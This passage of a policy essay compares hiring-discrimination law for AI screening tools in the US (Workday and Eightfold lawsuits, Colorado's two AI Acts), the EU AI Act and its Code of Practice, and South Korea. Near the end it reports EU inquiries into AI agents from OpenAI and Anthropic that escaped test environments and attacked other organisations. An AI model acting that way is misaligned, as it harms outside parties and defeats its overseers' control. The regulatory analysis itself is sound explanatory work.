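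The applicants also need data that indicates age. Workday says their expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could substitute for it. Graduation years are imperfect, since some people graduate at fifty and others leave the date off their CVs, but in a sample of thousands they would probably separate older applicants from younger ones well enough.

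Causation may be the applicants' weakest point. Workday says the applicants' expert declined to give an opinion on it. The company also says that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. Even if the software did increase rejections, this comparison would hardly show it. People usually join a lawsuit like this because almost everyone has turned them down, so their rejection rate will be close to 100 per cent in both groups. A better test would compare older and younger applicants, including successful ones, at employers with and without the feature.

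Finally, the defendant has to be able to pay. Workday processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. The company is a far better target than a small vendor with few customers. Still, paying $10,000 each to 15,000 people would total $150 million, and paying that to a million people would total $10 billion, enough to strain even a very large software company.

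Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she dissolves the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few probably would. The applicants argue that the case's cost and complexity make individual lawsuits unrealistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

### Kistler v. Eightfold and credit-reporting law

In January 2026 Erin Kistler and another job applicant sued Eightfold, a competing vendor, without alleging discrimination. They claim that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers background checks on job applicants. If so, applicants have the right to be told about the report, to see it and to dispute mistakes. Eightfold denies the claims, and the outcome depends largely on whether it assembles information about people for others to use or only processes what an employer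 already has.

This route avoids most of the difficulties in Mobley's case. The applicants don't need to show an impact ratio or prove that they lost a job because of the score, because the violation is the missing notice. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, without proof of loss. But a vendor could send every notice correctly and still rank women below equally qualified men. A win for Kistler would help those women mainly by letting them see their scores, which they could then use in a discrimination claim.

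### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley's argument that a vendor can be an employer's agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by a law firm that represents employers, predicts that the resulting ruling will significantly expand vendors' liability. The EEOC has since changed course, removing its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in early 2025. The presidential order against disparate-impact enforcement followed in April, and in September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based on disparate impact.

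The order's main argument is that disparate-impact liability nearly presumes discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, and therefore pushes employers to balance their workforces by race instead of hiring on merit. This argument has some merit. If the employer that was six women short of a 0.8 ratio advanced six more because they were women, it would be discriminating by sex to avoid a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court faced a similar conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) and ruled against a city that had discarded promotion exam results because too few Black candidates had passed.

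Defenders of disparate-impact theory can answer that a low ratio only starts the case, and that an employer can usually fix a biased tool without choosing anyone by sex. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, defended disparate-impact claims in Mobley's case, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. Bussing objects that discrimination law loses much of its point if nobody can challenge a hiring policy that disadvantages a protected group. The objection is especially persuasive for software, because its vendor and users may not know what it has learned.

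The president can't repeal Title VII, and private lawsuits continue. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by lawyers who defend employers, Maatman points out that Mobley's lawyers are still pursuing the theory despite the order. But the EEOC can demand an employer's records and bring a case at public expense. Without its help, an applicant has to find lawyers willing to spend years on a case like Mobley's, in which the defendant holds the main evidence.

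A harm that is easy to measure can therefore still have no legal remedy. The women's ratio of 0.53 would be the same under any administration, but without disparate-impact law they would have to prove that someone meant to exclude them. Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination failed on that point. For older applicants, the remedy already depends on where they sue. A 55-year-old in San Francisco can currently bring a federal disparate-impact claim over a biased ranking, but one in Miami cannot, because the Eleventh Circuit, which includes Florida, does not allow applicants to bring such claims. If Lin's ruling of June 2026 stands, the Miami applicant may be able to use California law instead, provided the vendor runs its software from California.

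## Colorado's AI Act: enacted in 2024, replaced in 2026

Lawsuits like Mobley's come after the harm. Colorado tried to make companies look for discrimination earlier through Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024. It was the first broad state law on AI in the United States, and it applied to developers and deployers. The legislature replaced it two years later, before the state had enforced any of it.

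### The duties in SB 24-205

The Act covered AI systems that played a substantial role in a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident, in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the Act defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. Because the definition included "impact", the duty covered disparate impact. Under reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, a company is at fault if it does less than a careful company would have done.

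The act backed this general duty with more specific ones. A developer had to give deployers documents on the system's purpose, training data, limitations and foreseeable risks, and on how it had evaluated the system. A deployer had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment every year and tell people that it was using AI. It also had to give anyone it turned down the reasons and a chance to correct wrong data or appeal. Developers and deployers had to notify the attorney general within 90 days of learning that their system had caused discrimination.

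If the employer with 700 applicants had been subject to the Act, its yearly assessment would have described the ranking's purpose, the known risks, the steps taken against them and the metrics used. A careful employer would probably have compared selection rates and found the women's ratio of 0.53. But the Act set no formula like New York's impact ratio, so another employer might have measured only how well the scores predicted performance. The duty to report applied only to unlawful discrimination, so an employer that believed its preference for unbroken careers was a business necessity could have concluded that it had nothing to report.

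One provision of the 2024 act did give companies a reason to look for violations. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a law firm's account of the change, describes a defence for companies that followed a recognised risk management framework and also found and fixed violations through testing, user feedback or internal review. The defence would have helped to protect employers from fines of up to $20,000 per violation, whereas an employer in New York that finds a low ratio has to publish it and gets nothing in return.

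### Delay and the failed compromise of 2025

Polis signed the bill with "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition, according to Kiowa County Press' *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. He expected the legislature to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to shape the law. Legislators tried and failed to revise it in spring 2025, then tried again at a special session that August.

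One bill in the special session would have let people who were turned down ask which personal characteristics (up to 20) had most influenced the decision. It would also have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount from either. Consumer and labour groups supported it. Business associations called the liability too heavy a burden and preferred a rival bill that reduced the duties and let only the attorney general sue. The two sides couldn't agree, and the legislature only moved the Act's start date to 30 June 2026.

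### xAI v. Weiser

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court to block the Act. Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes xAI's main claim, that the Act violated the First Amendment by making developers "embed the state’s preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, xAI said it would have to redesign, retrain or constrain its Grok model to comply. NetChoice, a trade association, based a similar argument on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case on private companies' editorial choices.

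This is easier to accept for a chatbot's essay on immigration than for a score that an employer uses to reject someone. An employer also expresses an opinion when it rejects a woman, but federal law has restricted such decisions since 1964. xAI's objection to the Act's compulsory disclosures is stronger. According to PPC Land, xAI argues that assessing the risk of discrimination is an "inherently subjective exercise". Selection rates are easy to calculate, but whether a gap between them is unlawful depends on what the job requires, and experts regularly disagree about that in court.

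xAI also called the Act unconstitutionally vague, and Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* includes "algorithmic discrimination" among the terms it considered badly defined. That criticism seems weak, because the definition referred to treatment and impact that other laws already prohibit. Companies had better reason to worry about "reasonable care", since nobody could tell them in advance how large a gap a careful employer would tolerate. A further claim concerned interstate commerce. xAI has its headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado, as the law firm Baker Botts notes, and it objected that the Act regulated work done entirely elsewhere.

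The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. The president had made a similar argument against disparate-impact liability in general in his 2025 order. The department also challenged an exemption for AI that companies used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", as quoted in JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The exemption was harder to defend, because a vendor could have read it as permission to raise some applicants' scores based on race.

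No court ruled on these arguments. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department asked for a pause because the legislature might replace the Act, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* explains that companies face no penalty or investigation for anything they do until 14 days after the court decides whether to block the law while the case continues.

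### SB 26-189 and the evidence it leaves out

Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, 47 days before the old Act's start date. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows many recommendations of a task force that the governor had convened, according to the Colorado House Democrats. Jones Walker and the text of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* together show how much changed:

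| Subject | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 | Evidence of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None beyond existing discrimination law | None directly |
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | None | None directly |
| Impact assessment | Every year, by deployers | None | Likely, if the company compared groups |
| Report to the attorney general | Within 90 days of learning of discrimination | None | Yes, if the company judged the outcome unlawful |
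| Developer's documents | Purpose, data, limitations, risks, evaluation | Uses, categories of data, limitations, known risks, updates | Some, if the developer tested for bias |
| Notice of AI use | Required | Required, but a public posting is enough | None, though it shows that software was involved |
| After a rejection | Reasons, data sources, correction, appeal | The software's role, data sources on request, correction, human review where commercially reasonable | About one person only |

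The old Act's yearly assessment and its report to the attorney general were the duties most likely to reveal a ratio of 0.53. SB 26-189 removed both, and it doesn't require anyone to compare outcomes by group. Deployers must keep records for three years, but the records only have to show compliance with the new Act. They may include version numbers and change logs, which would help an expert establish which version of a model ranked the applicants.

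Colorado's new law is broader than New York's in one respect, because it applies when software's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. An employer that avoids New York's audit by giving the software's score only 40 per cent of the weight would still have duties in Colorado.

If that employer turned down 630 of 700 applicants, it would have 30 days to tell each rejected applicant what role the software had in the decision. They could then ask for the tool's name, version and developer. These disclosures would have helped the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* show that software had scored them. But the 280 women among the 630 would not learn the women's impact ratio.

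Human review might not reveal the disparity either. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, and not simply defer to the software. But a reviewer looking at one woman's CV might reasonably prefer a candidate with more recent experience, and only a comparison of all 700 candidates would show that this preference disproportionately excludes women. If all 630 asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the employer would need 105 hours, and it could refuse if that was not commercially reasonable.

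The Act is more useful to someone who already has evidence. Under it, both developers and deployers may be liable under Colorado's discrimination laws for decisions their software materially influenced. In federal law, Mobley had to rely on the word "agent" for this point. The court divides liability by fault. If the women won $100,000 and the vendor was 70 per cent at fault, the vendor would normally owe $70,000 and the employer $30,000. The vendor can't use a contract to make the employer pay the vendor's share. But the Act creates no new joint and several liability, so if the vendor were bankrupt, the women could lose most of the money.

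Applicants can't sue over a missing notice, because only the attorney general can enforce the Act's own duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before acting, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. By comparison, New York City's new division has 36 specialists.

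### Rules, costs and the second pause

The Act required the attorney general to write detailed rules by January 2027. His department filed a draft on 11 August 2026 (Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). It received more than sixty comments and on 6 October published a revised draft that added a framework for deciding when software materially influences a decision (Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026)).

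Business groups still objected. Crenshaw (2026) wrote on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that companies needed at least twelve months after the final rules and that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs. The department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that the promise wasn't binding. Complaints about cost had followed Colorado's law from the start, but because SB 24-205 never operated, nobody could test them or measure how much discrimination the law would have prevented.

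The sponsors of SB 26-189 defended it as a balance between consumers and business. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, they argued that people denied a job or housing deserve to know the criteria and to have mistakes corrected. The Act gives them somewhat less than that, since an applicant can learn which categories of data the software used but not necessarily how much a career break counted against her. She can also correct a wrong date, but not a score.

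The department adopted the final rules on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company that refuses human review as commercially unreasonable must support the refusal with specific evidence. Relevant factors include the cost, the possible harm to the person and whether qualified staff are available. The employer facing 105 hours of work would therefore have to show more than inconvenience.

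Enforcement may still be delayed. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted, which would be until 17 December, to ask the court to block the new Act. The attorney general can't enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. xAI would need different arguments because the new Act drops the duty of reasonable care and the diversity exemption. Its complaint about compelled speech also looks weaker against a duty to state a product's name and version, though it could still object to being regulated by a state other than its own.

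### Impact assessments and general-purpose models

A more fundamental criticism is about whether the old Act's assessments suited general-purpose AI. Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, a newsletter essay, begins with a case where they make sense. A bank trains a model on its past loans to predict who will repay. Those records may reflect decades of discrimination, so there is reason to check the model before the bank uses it, and the check adds little time or expense to a project that is already slow and expensive.

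The essay then gives the example of a dentist who asks a general-purpose model to help with invoices. Within a minute the model has automated the paperwork, analysed patient records and proposed new prices. The prices could affect some groups of patients more than others, so the dentist must write an assessment of the system's purpose and intended uses. But the dentist needs to try the model to find out what those are, and can't try it in the business until the assessment is written. According to the essay, larger firms would respond by centralising decisions about AI, discouraging experiments and monitoring their employees.

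One reader replied that a business shouldn't make such changes before it understands the system, whatever one thinks of impact assessments. Another suggested that the AI could monitor the effects on different groups and propose remedies each year. The old Act also had an exemption that might have helped the dentist. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees didn't need their own assessment if they used a system as its developer intended, didn't train it on their own data and published the developer's assessment. The exemption might have covered invoicing, but would have been doubtful once the model built a pricing system from patient records.

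The criticism is persuasive for open-ended experiments but much less so for hiring. An employer that uses a general-purpose model to rank 700 CVs has a purpose as definite as the bank's, and it can calculate selection rates without knowing what else the model can do. The essay's proposal to exempt all such models would therefore remove the check even where it is feasible. Its other proposal, to cover only intentional discrimination, would not protect the women in the example.

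SB 26-189 partly avoids the problem by basing its coverage on how a company uses a model. The Act doesn't cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. An employer that set one up to rank applicants would probably still have to give them notices, but the developer would not have to give the employer documentation.

### Illinois, Connecticut and California

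Other states have adopted different parts of Colorado's original combination. Illinois bans discriminatory effects, and Connecticut requires notices to applicants. Since October 2026, Connecticut has also required employers to disclose in their official notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved (Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Legislators elsewhere may now hesitate to copy SB 24-205, which a July 2026 federal proposal singled out even after its repeal (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

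*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's new Act with California's rules on automated decisions, which were issued under California's privacy law and take effect on the same day. California's rules cover only businesses above certain size or data thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in yearly revenue, and only software that makes a decision without real human involvement. An employer falls outside those rules if its recruiter understands the software's score, considers other information and has authority to overrule the score. Colorado's Act would still cover that employer, whatever its size.

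Where California's rules apply, they give people more than Colorado's do. A business must explain how the software processed their information and what output it produced, and must generally let them either opt out or appeal to a human. An employer need not offer either option if it uses the tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job and the tool does so without unlawful discrimination. To rely safely on this exception, an employer would need to know whether its tool discriminates, so it has a reason to calculate selection rates even though the exception sets no ratio they must meet.

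## The EU AI Act: both aims in one law

The American laws described so far deal with automated decisions about people. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also deals with large-scale harm from the most advanced models. It sets different duties and start dates for each aim. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A Californian vendor therefore has its own duties in Europe, whereas New York City's audit law puts the duties on the vendor's customers.

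### Recruitment software as a high-risk system

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 4 includes software intended for recruitment, in particular for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The Act therefore covers an earlier stage of hiring than New York's law, which exempts software that invites people to apply. The rules cover even a small statistical model trained on a few thousand old CVs.

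Article 6(3) exempts software that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for departures from earlier decisions, or prepares for a human assessment. A program that puts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. But the exemption never applies to profiling, which EU data protection law defines as automated evaluation of personal aspects such as performance at work. Ranking 700 applicants by how well they suit a job almost certainly counts as profiling. An employer can sometimes avoid New York's audit by giving the score less weight, but doing so would not avoid the EU's rules.

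A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, removed the summary of those reasons from the database entry, though authorities can still ask for them. Outsiders will still be able to see who claims an exemption, while the students who searched for audit reports in New York had no such list.

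Providers have most of the duties. They must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct those biases. They must also write technical documentation, make the system keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. In the instructions, they must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. Providers of recruitment software carry out the conformity assessment themselves. New York requires much less work, but it does require an independent auditor.

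The employer must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system. A rejected applicant can ask what role the software played and what the main elements of the decision were, which is somewhat more than Colorado offers.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. In recruitment, this duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. A public hospital that ranks applicants for nursing jobs would have to do the assessment, but a supermarket chain that ranks applicants for cashier jobs would not. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission has published a draft template for the assessment and will take comments until 15 January 2027.

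None of these duties sets an impact ratio. The Act leaves such detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a provider that follows one complies with the law. Until the standards exist, vendors must look for bias without knowing how much is allowed. An employer could do everything the Act requires and never learn that its impact ratio for women was 0.53, unless the vendor's instructions included comparing selection rates.

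Measuring ethnic bias is harder in Europe because data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, health and religion. The European Union's amending regulation lets employers and vendors use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data will do, but they must delete it afterwards. The regulation expressly creates no obligation for employers to look for bias. Sex and age are not in the restricted categories, so the women's ratio doesn't depend on this permission.

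### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act's other track applies to models regardless of how people use them. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties.

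Under Article 3, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model.

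If half the employers in Europe used the same model and it disadvantaged women at all of them, the effect would be large enough to fit this definition. But the risk must also be specific to advanced capabilities, and a provider could argue that this one isn't, because weak models and spreadsheets also discriminate. The Act's preamble does, however, mention bias among the dangers of these models. Help with a complicated network attack fits the definition much better, since a weak model can't give it.

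A general-purpose AI model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators assess with technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the size and quality of the data set, the training compute and the number of business users.

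The presumption at 10^25 operations, set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*, means that not every model has to be tested. Ten thousand of the chips described earlier would pass this threshold in under twelve days. The Commission said in a set of questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies then made. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, which matters because compute is a disputed proxy for danger.

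The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can include a rebuttal based on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For example, a laboratory would have a good basis for a rebuttal if it used 2 × 10^25 operations on a training run and the resulting model did no better on benchmarks than models a tenth of its size. If the Commission rejects the rebuttal, the model stays in the category.

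Article 55 then imposes duties that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups under four headings. The provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers attack or try to misuse it. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion. The article doesn't set a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

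### The Code of Practice and its acceptance criteria

To turn these few lines into practical instructions, the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a safety and security chapter for its Code of Practice. The work took nine months, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the Commission published the result in July 2025. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) names the chairs as Marietje Schaake, Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*.

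The Code is voluntary, and companies may prove in other ways that they meet Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. But that certainty is limited, because under the EU's amending regulation a code, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption that a company complies with the law.

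Signatories must always assess the Code's four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission mentioned fundamental rights alongside the four, according to Help Net Security. So a laboratory must consider discrimination, but it needs to investigate further only if it concludes that discrimination by its model could be a systemic risk.

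The company first writes a safety framework describing how it will find, test and limit the risks. It reviews the framework at least every twelve months, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, before putting the model on the market. The most important decision, whether to proceed with the model, comes between the framework and the report. In Commitment 4, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise to specify their own criteria for acceptable risk and determine whether the model meets them before making that decision.

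For the named risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers that the company defines by capability, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. One laboratory might set its limit at breaking into a simulated hospital network in 50 per cent of attempts, and subtract ten percentage points as a margin. It could then accept a model that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts. A second laboratory might set its limit at 25 per cent and would have to add safeguards to the same model or hold it back. The Code sets no percentage that would rule out either limit. American regulators, by contrast, have given every employer the same rule of thumb, a ratio of 0.8.

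The company's freedom is limited because it must justify its criteria to the AI Office, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art. A laboratory that set its limit at 95 per cent while its competitors used 25 would find the difference hard to justify. CSET thought that the chapter went "far beyond current industry practices", which is probably fair as a comparison with what companies did in 2025. But those practices were a low bar, so exceeding them doesn't establish that the new ones are enough.

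### The timetable and the postponement of 2026

The duties for new models began a year before the date on which the hiring rules were supposed to start. The European Union's amending regulation has since widened the gap:

| Date | Hiring software | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on software that infers emotions at work | No duties yet |
| 2 August 2025 | No change | Duties start for new models |
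| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the high-risk rules, now abandoned | Commission can investigate and fine |
| 2 August 2027 | No change | Models sold before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start | No change |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems used by public authorities must comply | No change |

The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay. Standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were late, and companies would have had to comply without knowing what was required, at a cost that legislators thought too high. The Commission first proposed to tie the start date to the readiness of standards and guidance, but according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text sets fixed dates instead. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the hiring rules would have started. Fixed dates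 help companies plan, but if the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in 2027.

The postponement also enlarges an exemption. The high-risk rules don't apply to a system that is already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. One sale exempts every system of the same type and model, so a vendor could sell its ranking tool to a single customer in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged version to others for years. This may matter less for tools built on language models, because vendors often replace the underlying model. Replacing it ought to count as a significant change, but no court has decided that.

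The rules on hiring discrimination do not apply until December 2027, while the rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models have applied since 2025. The hiring rules were delayed because the EU lacked agreed documents on everything from data quality to logging, and offices in every member state to supervise a very large number of products. Those products also include software for exams, credit and border control, so the delay was not specific to hiring. The model rules needed much less preparation because they cover few companies, a single office enforces them, and each company chooses its own tests and limits. The regulation does not claim that bias is hard to measure, and anyone can calculate it from hiring records, whereas nobody can put a figure on catastrophic risk.

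Lobbying is another possible explanation. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules. They got a sixteen-month delay for most high-risk systems and no delay for models. European companies in every industry build and use high-risk systems, while most of the largest model developers are American, so legislators may have cared more about the cost of the high-risk rules.

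The order of the dates shows that a legislature can impose duties before anyone can measure the danger, if the duties are to investigate, take precautions and report. It also shows that a law against an easily calculated harm can still be unworkable, because companies need to know what result is good enough and somebody has to check that they achieve it. The dates are not evidence that the model duties have made a disaster less likely.

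### A frontier model that ranks job applicants

Suppose the employer with 700 applicants is a retailer in Dublin. It rents ranking software from a vendor, which built it on a laboratory's new model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The model is above the EU threshold but below California's. All three companies have duties, or will have them:

| Company | Duties in force in late 2026 | Added on 2 December 2027 |
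|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Evaluate and secure the model, mitigate systemic risk, report serious incidents, document the model for the vendor | Agree in writing what information and technical access the vendor needs |
| Vendor | None specific to ranking applicants | Risk management, checks for bias, documentation, conformity assessment, registration |
| Retailer | None specific to ranking applicants | Oversight, monitoring, logs, notice to applicants |

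If the women's ratio is 0.53, the laboratory may still have met every duty in its row, because it was testing for things like network attacks. The vendor should find the problem, and from December 2027 a national authority could order it to correct the software. If the retailer had reason to think that the software put applicants' rights at risk, it would have to suspend the ranking and tell the vendor and the authority. The laboratory would mainly help the vendor. Since the 2026 amendments, a laboratory that fails to make the written agreement can be fined, even if its model is open-source.

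The retailer would be making a mistake if it tried to save money by having a general chatbot rank the CVs. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general system to a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, so the retailer would have to meet every obligation in the vendor's row as well as its own. The chatbot's developer would normally have to give the retailer documentation and access for testing, but can avoid this by stating clearly that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. Colorado's new Act lets developers do something similar through their terms of use, so in both places the employers least prepared to test a model could get the least help.

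If a laboratory sells its own ranking product, the AI Office supervises both the model and the product, while the retailer remains under the Irish authorities. If an independent vendor makes the product, the national authority supervises both the vendor and the retailer. This division makes some sense, but evidence about one biased ranking could be split between two offices. A vendor that retrains the laboratory's model on old CVs does not normally become a model provider. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it would become one only if it used more than a third of the original training compute, here about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, which is far more than any vendor needs to adjust a ranking tool.

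The women don't have to wait for December 2027 to sue. EU equality law already prohibits indirect discrimination in recruitment, and once they present facts that suggest it, the employer must prove that there was none. But those facts are hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though a court may take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information. The high-risk rules would help because they require test records that no one otherwise has to create. Under the amended Article 77, a national equality body can obtain those records through the supervising authority. An applicant can't demand them herself, so she would depend on the equality body taking an interest in her case.

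### Enforcement and criticism

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, access models to run its own evaluations and order corrections. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, about a thousand times the theoretical yearly maximum in New York City.

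The office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some covered safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A missing summary is about the easiest violation to find, since an official only has to look for the document.

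In November the Commission again questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, which is a serious weakness in a system that relies on their reports.

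Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The companies may argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing but says they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the duty to prevent an escape would begin only after the model had escaped. The Code avoids this problem for companies that signed it, because its risk management measures apply throughout a model's life, including during development.

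Critics disagree about whether the EU does too much or too little. When Meta refused to sign the Code, it said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. That charge is hard to judge in general, because Article 55 already requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and the experts had to decide what that meant. Bloomberg notes that President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Most of the companies under scrutiny are American, but so are most of the companies that train models above the threshold.

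Safety advocates want tougher enforcement. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify providers' compute use and test results. Uuk summarises the letter in a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety. The letter is about frontier models, but its objection applies equally to recruitment software, whose providers will assess their own conformity. The AI Office can at least request a model and test it, while the New York agency has no comparable way to test a hiring tool.

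### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea also put both aims into one law, but started both parts on the same day, 22 January 2026. Its AI Basic Act treats hiring as a "high-impact" use, for which companies must manage risks, prepare to explain results and provide human oversight. Companies have a separate duty to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and meets further conditions. The shared start date is further evidence against explaining the EU's timetable by what regulators can measure, because Korean legislators faced the same difference between the two harms.

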